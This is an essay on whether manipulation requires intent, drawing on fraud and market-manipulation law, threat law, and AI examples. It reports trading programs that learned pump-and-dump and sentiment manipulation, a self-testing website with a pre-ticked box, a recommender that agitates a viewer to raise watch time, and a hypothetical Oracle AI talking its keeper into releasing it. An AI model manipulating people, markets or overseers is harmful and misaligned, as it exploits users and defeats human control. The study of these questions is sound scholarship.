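Klenk suggests detecting indifference in practice by comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to show this user reasons. In his example, a digital health assistant looks at a user's purchases and tells her that she should be ashamed of herself for ordering a particular meal. An assistant that aimed to show her reasons might have mentioned how much salt was in it. The difference suggests that something other than the aim of showing her reasons explains the first message.

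The test would also catch the cafeteria manager, who would have put up his sign about vitamins. But it would miss the politician, because a candidate who cared about the environment might have given the same speeches. It would also miss a sales assistant that had learned to give excellent reasons because its customers happened to respond to them. To find out whether the assistant was indifferent, we would have to examine what its developers had rewarded and what it would say to customers who were easier to fool.

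## Fraud and market manipulation: laws that accept recklessness in place of intent

Klenk compares manipulators to people who don't care whether what they say is true. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords had to decide whether such people commit fraud. A company planned to run trams in and around Plymouth. Parliament had allowed it to use horses and, if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented, steam. In 1883 the directors claimed in a prospectus that the company had "the right to use steam or mechanical motive power, instead of horses". Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused to allow steam except on certain stretches, the company folded, and Peek sued the directors for deceit.

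In *Derry v Peek*, the trial judge found that the directors had believed what they wrote. The Court of Appeal held them liable anyway, because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief. The House of Lords, then the highest court, sided with the trial judge. Lord Herschell said that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He thought the third case was an instance of the second, since a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it.

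Recklessness in fraud is closer to the indifference that Duff and Klenk describe than to the recklessness of the *Model Penal Code*, which consists in consciously disregarding a risk. Sir Horace Davey, who argued the directors' case, distinguished carelessness that leads to an untrue statement from not caring whether the statement is true. A director who misreads the Act because he is in a hurry is careless in the first sense. A director who never opens it and writes whatever will sell shares doesn't care about the truth, even if it never occurs to him that he is taking a risk.

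Deceit also requires something like Baron's aim, because the speaker must want the other person to act on what he says. If what Dana told Eve about their friends' cars was false, and Eve lost money by relying on it, Dana's lack of a plan to mislead her would be no defence. But the parallel with manipulation holds only for false statements. The father who wears his son down until the son sells his motorbike may be reckless about how he gets his way, but he does not commit fraud.

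### Why honest belief is a defence

Davey argued that if a belief without good grounds were enough for fraud, "a negligent, improvident, or wrong-headed man" would be a fraudster. To accuse someone of fraud, or of manipulation on Noggle's account, is to accuse them of dishonesty. Lord Bramwell was glad to clear five men of good character of fraud, though he strongly disapproved of the directors among them who had accepted their shares from the company's contractor.

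Even when the defence succeeds, Lord Bramwell pointed out, someone misled by an innocent but important misstatement may be able to cancel the contract, and someone who received a warranty can sue if it is broken. A defendant who loses a fraud action must bear all the consequences of his false statement, which may cost him much more.

A defendant can't escape liability simply by saying that he believed his own statement. If nobody could reasonably have believed it, that is evidence that he didn't either. Lord Halsbury was "not altogether satisfied" with the directors' story and would have liked to hear more about how they drafted the prospectus. Peek's lawyers argued that Derry had never bothered to consider whether the statement was true. If the judges had accepted this, Derry would have been liable under their own rule.

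Parliament later made it easier for investors to recover money from careless directors. LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek*, a case note updated in March 2026, reports that the decision is still good law but that the Directors Liability Act 1890 followed shortly afterwards to fill the gap it had left. Parliament could therefore protect investors from careless directors without calling those directors fraudsters. Someone who thinks that manipulation requires intent could likewise support penalties for careless influence without calling it manipulation.

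### Threats and the risk of silencing people

Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, but he opened new accounts. Some messages suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado's courts asked only whether a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening, and a jury convicted him.

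In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits when someone can be convicted of making threats. Prosecutors must show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence, but they do not have to show that he meant to threaten anyone.

The majority rejected Colorado's purely objective test because it could frighten people out of saying things they have a right to say. A tenant writing an angry letter to his landlord may not be sure how a reasonable person would read it. Even if he is sure, he may worry that a court will get it wrong or that he will have to pay a lawyer. He has more room for error if prosecutors have to prove something about his state of mind.

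But the justices also declined to require purpose or knowledge, which would have made dangerous people harder to convict while adding little protection for harmless speech. They pointed to defamation law, where a public figure can already win damages by proving that the speaker recklessly disregarded the truth, and saw no reason to protect threats more than defamation. The Court requires more than recklessness for incitement, because a lower standard could punish political speeches that only come close to it.

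In the majority's view, whether a message is a threat depends on what it conveys to its recipient. The speaker's state of mind, including recklessness, affects only whether the state may punish him. An influence-centred theorist could similarly say that the honest Irving is a manipulator but not to blame. Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed, arguing that threats in the legal sense already include a mental element, much as some philosophers argue that manipulation does.

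The opinion also distinguishes knowing what a message contains from knowing how others will take it. Someone who unknowingly delivers a threatening letter in a sealed envelope is not liable. The lamp-shop owner who never reads her program's false messages is a little like this courier, but she chose the program's goal and can read the messages whenever she likes.

### From fraud to market manipulation

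American securities law began closer to the strict-intent view. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), customers of a brokerage who had lost money in a fraudulent scheme sued its auditors for failing to uncover it, but did not claim that the auditors had meant to deceive anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the customers. They had relied on Rule 10b-5, a regulation whose wording could cover any conduct that has the effect of defrauding investors, whether intentional or not. The Court refused to read the rule that way because the underlying statute covers only intentional wrongdoing. It took the statute's word "manipulative" to imply intentional or wilful conduct.

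In a footnote, the Court left open whether recklessness might sometimes be enough. Two years later, in *Rolf v. Blyth, Eastman Dillon*, a federal appeals court held that it was enough, at least where the defendant owed the victim a special duty of loyalty. In 2007 the Supreme Court noted that every appeals court to consider the question had accepted some form of recklessness. Carelessness alone is still not enough, and many of these courts define recklessness strictly, as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger the defendant either knew about or must have known about because it was so obvious.

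A different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees futures and other commodity contracts. In 2011 it adopted two rules against manipulation. Rule 180.1 makes it unlawful to use a manipulative device or make a misleading statement "intentionally or recklessly". The CFTC explained that this covers fraud and fraud-based devices whether or not the trader intended to create an artificial price, and whether or not one resulted. Rule 180.2 forbids manipulating a price or trying to. Its text doesn't specify a mental state, but the established test for price manipulation requires specific intent, meaning the trader must have set out to produce a price that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand.

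Lawyers who defend traders have objected most to the use of recklessness where the trades are real. Yeres, Houck and Stuart (2019), in *A Bridge Too Far*, argue that specific intent separates innocent open-market trades from manipulation. A refinery's buyer who needs two million barrels of oil knows that such a large order will push up the price, and a speculator who wants to push up the price might place exactly the same order. Noggle similarly points out that honest and manipulative people often use identical methods.

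The objection is weaker if only taking an unjustifiable risk counts as reckless, because a refinery that needs oil has a good reason to buy it. But then a regulator has to explain which effects on prices are unjustifiable without simply calling them manipulative. Baron faces the same task in specifying what a manipulator is reckless about. The CFTC's phrase "fraud-based" suggests that some deception is necessary. But according to the law firm Clifford Chance, the CFTC has claimed that it can also prosecute people who recklessly affect prices through genuine trading.

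### A program that learned to pump and dump

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) describes a trading program that came to distort prices although its builder had suggested no strategy. Mizuta simulated a market for one stock, with 900 other traders who gave some weight to the stock's underlying value but mostly followed recent price trends. The program started with 10,000 random lists of 800 moves. Each move was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The software scored every list by its profit, kept the best 400, bred new lists from them with random changes, and repeated this for 1,500 generations.

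Under the winning list, the program first bought heavily, which pushed up the price. The trend-followers then bought because the price was rising, and their buying kept it rising after the program had almost stopped. The program then sold them its shares at the higher price, a pattern traders call a "pump and dump".

Mizuta also ran the process with prices that the program's trades could not move, as in the common practice of testing a strategy on historical data. This time the program just bought the stock while it was cheap. A builder who rewards profit in a market that reacts to trades therefore risks teaching the program to manipulate prices, a risk that training only on past prices avoids.

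Mizuta ran the whole experiment only once, and each list of moves was tailored to one sequence of behaviour by the other traders. The experiment shows that a program can arrive at manipulation without instruction, but not how often this would happen. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained a more flexible program that had no information about how its trades affected prices. After 500 practice rounds, it bought for twenty steps and sold everything on the last. This was reliably profitable when random price movements were small or moderate, but not when they were large.

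However, these researchers were looking for manipulation. They designed a market in which it could be profitable and required the program to start and finish with no shares. Their scoring formula also rewarded buying at each step, and when they reversed its sign, the program sold first instead. Mizuta's program is simpler but is a better example of manipulation that nobody asked for.

Suppose a fund trains a program like Mizuta's to trade wheat futures, with no instruction except to make money, and Nora is in charge of it. The program drives up the price of wheat and sells at the peak. Who could be liable depends mostly on what Nora knew. The last column shows the result under a hypothetical negligence rule like the one the Court of Appeal wanted in *Derry v Peek*.

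| What Nora knew | Rule 180.2: specific intent | Rule 180.1: recklessness is enough | A negligence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never occurred to her that the program might do this | Nobody | Nobody, unless the danger was so obvious that she must have known | Nora and the fund, if a careful firm would have tested for it |
| A test report warned her that it might, and she let it trade anyway | Probably nobody | Nora and the fund, if genuine trades can be a manipulative device | Nora and the fund |
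| She saw what it was doing and kept it running for that reason | Nora and the fund | Nora and the fund, with the same proviso | Nora and the fund |

The price of wheat is equally distorted in every row. Mizuta cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino's worry that, under American rules, the builder of such a program might escape responsibility if he did not intend it to manipulate. A fund can usually be held liable for what its employees do at work, but the program is not an employee and has no intention that a court could attribute to the fund.

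Rule 180.1 helps in the middle row, but it still gives Nora a reason not to commission the test report. Published results like Mizuta's don't make her reckless in the Code's sense unless she knows about them, although they may help a prosecutor argue that the danger was obvious. Mizuta suggests requiring builders to prevent their programs from manipulating markets. Such a duty would apply even in the top row and, like the Act of 1890, would not require proof of dishonesty.

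### Proof, free speech and prices

The courts' acceptance of recklessness does not show that Baron is right about what manipulation is. In *Counterman*, the majority chose recklessness as a compromise between protecting victims and protecting speakers. It would have had no reason to compromise if it had only been defining the word "threat". At most, the decision supports the idea that consciously disregarding a risk to someone can be bad enough to punish.

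Legal standards also depend on what lawyers can prove, since a prosecutor has to infer a trader's state of mind from emails and trading records, whereas a philosopher can simply stipulate Irving's. In *Tracking the Expansion of CFTC's Manipulation Rule* (2022), Arnold & Porter observes that the CFTC no longer has to prove an artificial price under Rule 180.1, which in effect turns attempted manipulation into manipulation. The firm adds that private plaintiffs should still have to prove an artificial price to show that they lost money. A regulator may want an easier standard to deter more people, even if it agrees that a reckless trader is less to blame than a scheming one.

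Manipulating a market is also different from manipulating a person. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated traders who distort a benchmark, a published figure that determines who pays whom under other contracts. The manipulator does worse on the trades but gains more from the contracts tied to the benchmark, at the expense of whoever holds the other side. Someone on the losing side may never have seen the trades or made a decision because of them, so he can lose money without anyone interfering with his reasoning.

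A program that writes to other traders is closer to Iago than Mizuta's program is. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a simulated trading program control of a language model that could post on a social media feed read by other simulated traders. The program learned to increase its profits by manipulating how positive or negative its posts were. If a program did this with false posts to real readers, *Derry v Peek* would seem to apply more directly than it does to Mizuta's. But Lord Herschell's test is hard to use on a machine. If the program has no beliefs, it makes every statement without believing it, so all its false statements would be fraudulent, including those that would be honest mistakes in a person.

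## A streak of mud and a self-testing website: manipulation without a mind

Leila runs a hotel-booking website that also sells cancellation insurance. She wants the insurance page to be good but has no firm idea what that means, so she lets software choose the design. The software can vary three details: whether the box for adding insurance starts empty or ticked, whether the text beside it is large or small, and whether that text is black or pale grey. It shows each of the eight possible designs to 1,000 visitors and keeps the one that sells the most insurance.

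These figures are invented for illustration. The plainest design, an empty box beside large black text, sells 40 policies. A ticked box beside small grey text sells 210, because many customers don't notice that they are buying anything. The software now shows this design to everyone. With 10,000 visitors a month, the site sells about 2,100 policies instead of 400, and Leila sees only that revenue has gone up. If sales from the plain design reflect how many people want insurance, about 1,700 customers a month are paying for something they wouldn't have chosen.

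Companies can already fully automate such tests, so that the software installs the winning design without anyone's approval. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) uses these tests as an example of influence that many people would call manipulative although nobody had the intentions that Noggle's account requires. Baron's account doesn't clearly cover Leila either, since she hasn't noticed any risk. Klenk can say that the page functions manipulatively. Another option is to leave minds out of the definition and look at what happens to the customers.

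### Looking at the person influenced

Allen Wood takes this approach. As Harrison explains it, Wood holds that coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative, while manipulation makes the alternatives less attractive without removing them. Harrison illustrates the reasoning with afallen tree that pins him to the ground, leaving him no freer to move than if someone had pushed it onto him.

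Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson discuss Wood's view in *Manipulative machines*, a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). Wood holds that manipulation bypasses or subverts people's rational decision-making, and disrupts ways of choosing that they would endorse on reflection. He thinks there can be manipulation without a manipulator, meaning that an institution manipulates people though no individual or group does. His examples are the free market and advertising, which he says encourage people to think only of their own lives and the near future, and to feel that they owe nothing to anyone outside their immediate circle.

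Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition also describes only the influence. On her account, manipulation directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest or are unlikely to be in the circumstances. The definition is easier to follow from an earlier draft, Barnhill's *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, where she builds it up from cases:

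- A father slips his daughter a drug that makes her more agreeable, and she cancels a trip he dislikes. Barnhill thinks this is too indirect to be manipulation, which works on beliefs, desires and emotions themselves.
- An adviser persuades a president to invade a country by telling him that it will help him get re-elected. The president becomes more selfish than he ought to be, but Barnhill doesn't think the adviser has manipulated him, because he has appealed to the president's self-interest.
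- A nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. This is manipulation even though the medicine is good for him, because being moved in this way is typically not in a person's interest.

Barnhill also describes a homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the smell will make buyers keener on the house, and a bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window. She thinks only the homeowner manipulates people, because the smell of cookies is an acceptable reason to buy cookies but a poor reason to buy a house.

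The draft still required manipulation to be intentional and the ideals to be the manipulator's own. The 2014 definition drops both requirements, but Barnhill left open whether manipulation can be unintentional, writing that the answer "depends upon who you ask".

Leila's page fits both accounts. Her customers believe they are paying only for a room, and few would endorse buying insurance because they didn't notice a box.

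Baron replies to Wood that it is a stretch to say the institution of advertising manipulates people, and that we should say advertisers do, individually or in groups. Pepp and colleagues point out that this works better for advertising than for capitalism, where it is hard to name a manipulator. It doesn't work well for the website either, because although we could name Leila, she had no idea what the page was doing. In another chapter of the volume, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that when online systems manipulate people by maximising their engagement, the manipulation emerges from many contributions and can't be traced to any one person's intentions.

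### A walker and a shopper

If only the influence matters, manipulation may be much more common than anyone supposed. Pepp and colleagues describe Jane, who learned as a child that stepping on a crack would break her mother's back, and still avoids cracks in the pavement. One day she mistakes a thin, straight streak of mud for a crack. The mud gives her a false belief, a pointless desire to step round it and an unwarranted fear. It deceives her, pressures her and, because she reacts out of superstition, bypasses her reason. The mud's influence seems to have every fault that a definition like Barnhill's might require, yet nobody would say that the mud manipulates her.

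A person, like a streak of mud, can influence someone without manipulating them. For example, Daniel has recently left a destructive relationship built around heavy drinking. While shopping, he sees a stranger who looks like his ex-partner. He is overcome with longing for the excitement of that relationship and wants to buy alcohol. The stranger has directly influenced his desires for the worse, but has not manipulated him.

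Pepp and colleagues conclude that an influence-centred theorist who called the mud and the stranger manipulators would be using the word figuratively. They propose that a behaviour or feature can manipulate someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence that person, or others relevantly like them, in the way it does. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it has to be combined with an account of bad influence such as Barnhill's.

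| Case | Faulty attitude | Does the feature or behaviour occur partly because it tends to cause this? | Can it be manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The streak of mud | Jane fears a crack that isn't there | No, it would look the same if nobody were superstitious | No |
| The stranger's face | Daniel wants to get drunk | No, the stranger was born with it | No |
| Peg's watch | Her nephew feels guiltier than he should | No, she likes buying presents | No |
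| Joan's watch | Her nephew feels guiltier than he should | Yes, if Manne is right about Joan's motive | Yes |
| Leila's ticked box | Customers think they are paying only for a room | Yes, once the software has picked it as the winner | Yes |

The condition therefore lets an influence-centred theorist distinguish Joan from Peg, who exert the same influence, but it does so through Joan's motive. The guilt her gifts cause can explain why she gives them only if something in her, conscious or not, responds to that effect. The condition adds that other things, such as a record of what sold, can play the same role as a motive.

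The same goes for institutions. Pepp and colleagues suggest that advertisers repeat jingles partly because a tune stuck in people's heads makes them buy on a whim. In an abstract on the website of the consumer group Public Citizen, the legal scholar Tamara Piety writes that the persuasion industry tests its tactics by trial and error, and "if a tactic works, we get more of it". The story for capitalism is more complicated. Perhaps markets hide the wider consequences of what people buy, and keep doing so partly because short-sighted buying keeps the system going. Pepp and colleagues admit that these stories are vastly oversimplified. They claim only that if nothing like these stories is true, it is much less plausible that capitalism or advertising manipulates anyone.

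### What the explanation has to explain

Luca, the honest officer who tells Othello about the handkerchief in the same words Iago would have used, seemed to count against influence-centred views. The new condition seems to rule him out as a manipulator, because Iago speaks in order to mislead Othello and Luca doesn't. But this depends on how we describe the influence. Luca tells Othello about the handkerchief partly because doing so will convince him of the affair. Both men therefore satisfy the condition if the influence is "making Othello believe in the affair", but only Iago does if it is "making Othello believe something false".

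Anscombe's example of the man sawing Smith's plank raises this problem for intention, and here it arises for explanation. To clear Luca, we have to require that the *fault* in the influence help to explain the behaviour. Leila's page meets this stricter requirement. The ticked box sold more policies because customers overlooked it. If they had all noticed it, most would have unticked it and another design might have won.

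During the test, the software shows the ticked box to 1,000 visitors because it shows every design to 1,000 visitors, not because the box misleads people. Taken literally, the condition therefore has the odd implication that the site doesn't manipulate those visitors but does manipulate people who see the identical page a week later. The test exists to find out what sells, but that doesn't explain why this design was part of it.

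If a programmer on a rival site leaves the box ticked by mistake and nobody ever checks the sales, the rival's customers lose just as much money, but it seems reasonable to call them victims of a mistake rather than of manipulation. If so, nobody can tell whether a page manipulates its users just by looking at it. One also has to know how the box came to be ticked and why it has stayed that way.

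Certain orchids also satisfy the condition. They look and smell so much like female wasps that males try to mate with them and carry off their pollen, and they have these features because they fool wasps. Yet most people would say that an orchid manipulates a wasp only figuratively. Pepp and colleagues could deny that a wasp has beliefs or desires that can fall short of an ideal. That would explain why the wasp is not a victim of manipulation, but not why an orchid is an unlikely manipulator. Leila's software, which tries variations and keeps the ones that succeed, seems at least as much like the orchid as like Joan.

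### Speaking loosely

Pepp and colleagues take seriously the possibility that software, too, manipulates people only in a manner of speaking. People say that a thermometer tells them the temperature, or that a crime scene suggests a struggle, without believing that either has anything in mind. A philosopher convinced that manipulation requires intent could treat the sentence "the website manipulates its customers" the same way and still find it useful.

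Imagining that a system has a mind might help us predict what it will do. If we imagine that Leila's software *wants* to sell insurance and doesn't care how, we can guess that it will find some other trick when she removes the ticked box. But this can also mislead us. Pepp and colleagues suggest that it may work for algorithms, which tend to reflect how their programmers think, and cause confusion when applied to a tobacco company. Someone who pictures the company as one scheming person may look for a secret plan when the problem is how it pays its sales staff.

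The other use is moral and practical. People may call a program manipulative so that they can criticise its developers, think about the harm it does and decide who should prevent it, without imagining that it has beliefs or goals. Pepp and colleagues concede that such talk may turn out to be unhelpful, and that we might understand our dealings with algorithms better if we gave up the word, though they doubt it.

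Sven Nyholm, another contributor to the volume, uses a more careful term, saying that machines exert "manipulation-like influence." This lets us say that Leila's page affects customers much as a dishonest salesman would, without deciding whether software could have intentions. But we still have to specify how the two are alike. In both cases, the customer makes a similar mistake and loses money. If the salesman's contempt for the customer is part of what makes him a manipulator, the website resembles him only in its effects on the customer.

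### Choosing a concept for a purpose

Pepp and colleagues prefer a third approach, taken from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. They first ask what legitimate purposes a concept has, then look for the concept that serves those purposes best, even if it differs from our current one. They doubt that people share a single concept of manipulation anyway, rather than a cluster of related ones.

One purpose, they suggest, is to find and stop things that repeatedly lead people astray. This is a good reason to leave out the mud. It will probably never frighten anyone except Jane, and removing everything that might startle a superstitious walker would take enormous effort and prevent very little. Leila's page misleads about 1,700 people a month and will continue to, because it stays in place by misleading them. The explanatory condition picks out exactly these self-sustaining cases. It also covers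 people, animals, institutions and machines, so we can ask whether a machine manipulates anyone without first settling whether it has a mind.

That last advantage matters most to researchers who worry about very capable AI. Pepp and colleagues begin with Oracle AI, a proposed system that could only answer questions, so that it could not pursue dangerous goals of its own. It might still talk to its human keeper in a way that made her so fond of it that she ignored her good reasons for containing it and set it free. People who call this manipulation do so without first establishing that the system would have intentions, and the keeper would need to guard against it before that question was settled.

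However, a concept can have several purposes that conflict. If we mainly want to decide whom to trust, Noggle's concept may serve us better, since it picks out schemers. Barnhill, writing in the same volume eight years after her own definition, advises against getting bogged down in definitions. When someone calls an online influence manipulative, she suggests finding out what worries them and then asking whether the influence really is a problem in that respect. This is easy in Leila's case. People are paying for insurance without knowing it, and that would be a good complaint even if we never used the word "manipulation".

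### Are rules without intent easier to enforce?

Pepp and colleagues also argue that a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intent would help lawmakers. To regulate people's manipulativeness, officials would have to make binding judgments about what those people intended and believed, and the officials would often be wrong. An influence and the factors that sustain it are generally easier to assess "in an objective and unbiased manner".

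Leila's website supports half of this claim. Her software's records show that the design with the ticked box sold 210 policies, compared with 40 for the plain design, and went live for that reason. An inspector can read this without asking what Leila hoped would happen, and she gains nothing by never opening the records.

The other half of the claim is doubtful, because the inspector must also decide whether the influence makes people fall short of an ideal. This is simple when customers don't know what they are buying. Suppose instead that the winning page had an empty box under a photograph of a family asleep on an airport floor, and that it sold 90 policies. The inspector couldn't tell from the sales records whether the photograph made customers worry too much or those who saw the plain page worried too little. Barnhill observes in her draft that people disagree about whether a sad film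 is manipulative because they disagree about how sad it is right to feel. She found some of Barack Obama's campaign speeches manipulative because they inspired more hope than their content warranted, but most of her friends thought the hope was perfectly appropriate. An official's rulings on such questions would be at least as fallible as judgments about intentions. Courts have also had far more practice judging intentions, as when the judges in *Derry v Peek* decided what the tram company's directors had believed.

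A legislature could ban pre-ticked boxes without defining manipulation. But software that tests every permitted design may then choose something nearly as bad, such as including the insurance in the price and hiding the link that removes it. A general rule against manipulation would also cover new designs like this, but only if officials could agree on which designs are manipulative.

Any rule must also be addressed to somebody, since fining a web page would achieve nothing. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a shorter statement of the argument in *Manipulative machines*, names the algorithm as the manipulator but places the duty on companies, which should take appropriate precautions before they release such systems. This is sensible, but a strict-intent theorist could support the same duty under another name, as with the careless directors after *Derry v Peek*. The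 inspector can use the intent-free concept to identify which pages to look at. To decide what Leila's company should have done about them, we also have to ask what it knew or could have found out.

### Whom can the customer blame?

Omar, one of Leila's customers, finds the insurance on his bill. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a statement or action manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. He offers two objections to such influence that Omar might raise. The first is that it may lead people to choose what benefits the manipulator instead of themselves. This objection applies to the website unchanged, since Leila's company has Omar's money. The second is that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and is an affront to their dignity.

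It is much harder to see how software that counts sales could insult anyone. Harrison, who compared a barking dog with a person who makes threats, thinks that only the person could take away someone's dignity, and that a manipulator can do so too. If so, whether Omar was insulted depends on whether the website is more like the person or the dog. He can reasonably feel insulted if Leila looked at the figures and decided that customers like him weren't worth a clear page. If nobody ever thought about him, he lost the same money but may not have been insulted in the same way.

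Defenders of intent-free accounts can reply that whether something is manipulation and whether anyone is to blame for it are separate questions. On this view, calling the website manipulative describes what it does to Omar and why it keeps doing it, not who has wronged him. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the word "manipulative". When a man says that his brother manipulated him, his friends understand that his brother has used him and owes him an explanation, which they could not infer if he said the same about a website.

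Jongepier and Klenk describe the uncertainty that results. When one person manipulates another, the victim usually knows who did it and roughly how to respond, often with anger or disappointment. People who learn that an online system has manipulated them are more often confused, resigned or tired of hearing about it. Omar could write to Leila and ask for his money back. If she apologises and unticks the box, he will find it hard to stay angry with her. If she refunds him but leaves it ticked for everyone else, he will know that she is to blame.

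## A video recommender: what a machine's aim and a machine's recklessness could be

Leila's software only counted sales, so nothing in it corresponded to a customer's mistake. Other software predicts how each person will react and uses the prediction to choose what to show them. Such a system might satisfy both Baron's account of manipulation and an influence-centred one, if it has an aim and is reckless about the means. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites Baron as holding that a manipulator need not be aware of an intent to manipulate. That makes her account attractive for machines, because nobody has to show that a machine is aware of any such intent. But we still have to explain what an aim and recklessness could be in something that may have no mind.

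Suppose a system recommends one video to Mina in the morning and more in the evening, and its score is the total number of minutes she watches. For the morning it has two candidates. Video A is about mending bicycles. Mina would watch it for 10 minutes and come back for another 10 in the evening. Video B is about burglaries in her town, which has hardly any. She would watch only 8 minutes of it, but it would leave her agitated all day, and in the evening she would watch 15 minutes of similar videos. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

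A planner that adds up both sessions picks B because it yields 23 minutes of viewing, while A yields 20. If B had no effect on Mina's mood, she would watch 10 minutes in the evening as usual and B would yield only 18 minutes, so the planner would pick A. Her agitation therefore seems to be the planner's means of getting more minutes.

### Incentive and intent

Carroll and colleagues distinguish a system's incentives from its intent. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so increases its reward during training. One can check for this by drawing a causal diagram. In Mina's case, the recommendation affects her mood, her mood affects how long she watches in the evening, and those minutes count towards the score. Because a path runs from the choice to the score through her mood, the system has an incentive to influence her mood. It has this incentive even if it never acts on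 it, for instance because it has had too little training to discover that choosing B raises the score.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition makes no claim about minds or moral status and does not excuse the designers. Its purpose is to separate systematic influence from accidents. Many systems occasionally try a random option to learn from the result. If a random try shows Mina video B, she is just as agitated and the choice still scores well, but the system did not choose the video to agitate her.

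We also can't infer a system's aim from its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and carried on to the right. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, did go for the coin. The first program had been rewarded for collecting coins but had learned to run to the end of the level. Similarly, a recommender rewarded for minutes watched might have learned to favour alarming videos, and go on showing them to people who switch off at once. To find out its aim, we have to change the circumstances and watch what it does. Joan's motive would likewise show in what she did when a gift failed to make her nephew feel guilty.

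### Giving the other video the same effect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention using an agent's beliefs about causes and its utilities, which are numbers for how good it finds each outcome. They start with intended *acts*. An agent intended an act if it performed the act, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to turn out better. The planner's choice of B qualifies, since 23 is more than 20. But every choice that maximises a score also qualifies, and we can't use this definition to determine which of the results were intended.

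By their rough test for results, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. The planner intends Mina's agitation by this test, because without it B brings only 18 minutes. However, the test fails when someone has more than one sufficient reason to act. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella will be having lunch. He wants both dead, and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant the bomb if it could harm only Rufus or only Sibella, so by the rough test he intends neither death.

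The full definition reverses the thought experiment. It leaves the chosen act as it is and gives its effects to the alternatives. An agent intends to affect some variables *O* by doing *a* if *O* belongs to a set *O′* such that

EU(*a*) ≤ the highest EU(*a′*, with *O′* fixed at the values it would have under *a*), for *a′* in REF(*a*)

and no smaller part of *O′* satisfies the same condition. EU is expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs, and REF(*a*) is the set of alternatives we compare the act with. For the planner, *a* is showing B, the only alternative is showing A, and *O′* is Mina's mood. If she were going to be just as agitated after A, then A would bring 10 + 15 = 25 minutes, which is more than B's 23. Once the agitation comes free, the planner has no reason to show B, so it intends to affect her mood.

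To intend a particular outcome, such as her being agitated, the agent must also think that outcome is possible, and no other outcome it thinks is possible can have a higher expected utility. The planner meets these conditions if agitation is the most profitable mood that B might produce.

The two tests can disagree about a recommender. Suppose a third video, C, holds Mina for 12 minutes and agitates her just as B does, for a total of 27 minutes. Without the agitation, C would still bring 22 minutes and beat A, so the agitation is not intended by the rough test. It is intended by the full definition, because A would reach 27 only if we gave it both C's morning minutes and C's effect on her mood. This kind of result is right for Louis, but it is less convincing for a man who takes the better paid of two similar jobs, which also offers free lunches, and would have taken it without them. The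 definition implies that he intends to get the lunches too.

Ward and colleagues make this definition more specific. On their account, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another act would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. They object to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible. In their example, a recommender scores whenever a user watches. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the highest score, but the system can't make this happen. They argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the system intends the user to watch only when he falls asleep. Their own definition rules this out, because under it an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

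All these definitions depend on which variables the model contains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five others. The person who diverts the trolley intends the man to be hit but not to die if the model treats being hit and dying as separate variables, but intends the death if they are a single variable. Similarly, a planner can intend to agitate Mina if its model has a variable for her mood, but can intend only the minutes if its model links videos directly to evening minutes. The answer to Anscombe's question about the description under which an act is intentional therefore depends on which variables an engineer, or a training process, has put in the model.

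### A means with a fault that nobody aimed at

Even a planner that intends to agitate Mina may lack the intent to manipulate that the strict-intent view requires. Agitating her is manipulative because she has no good reason to be agitated. Suppose her town really did have a wave of burglaries, and B would alarm her no more than the facts justified. If she still watched for 23 minutes, the planner would still pick B. Her agitation is therefore a means of keeping her watching, but her lack of a good reason for it is only a side effect.

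The planner contains no standard for how agitated Mina should be, so it is not much like Iago, who needs Othello to be wrong. It is more like Dana, who would have been just as happy to get Eve's car by making a good argument.

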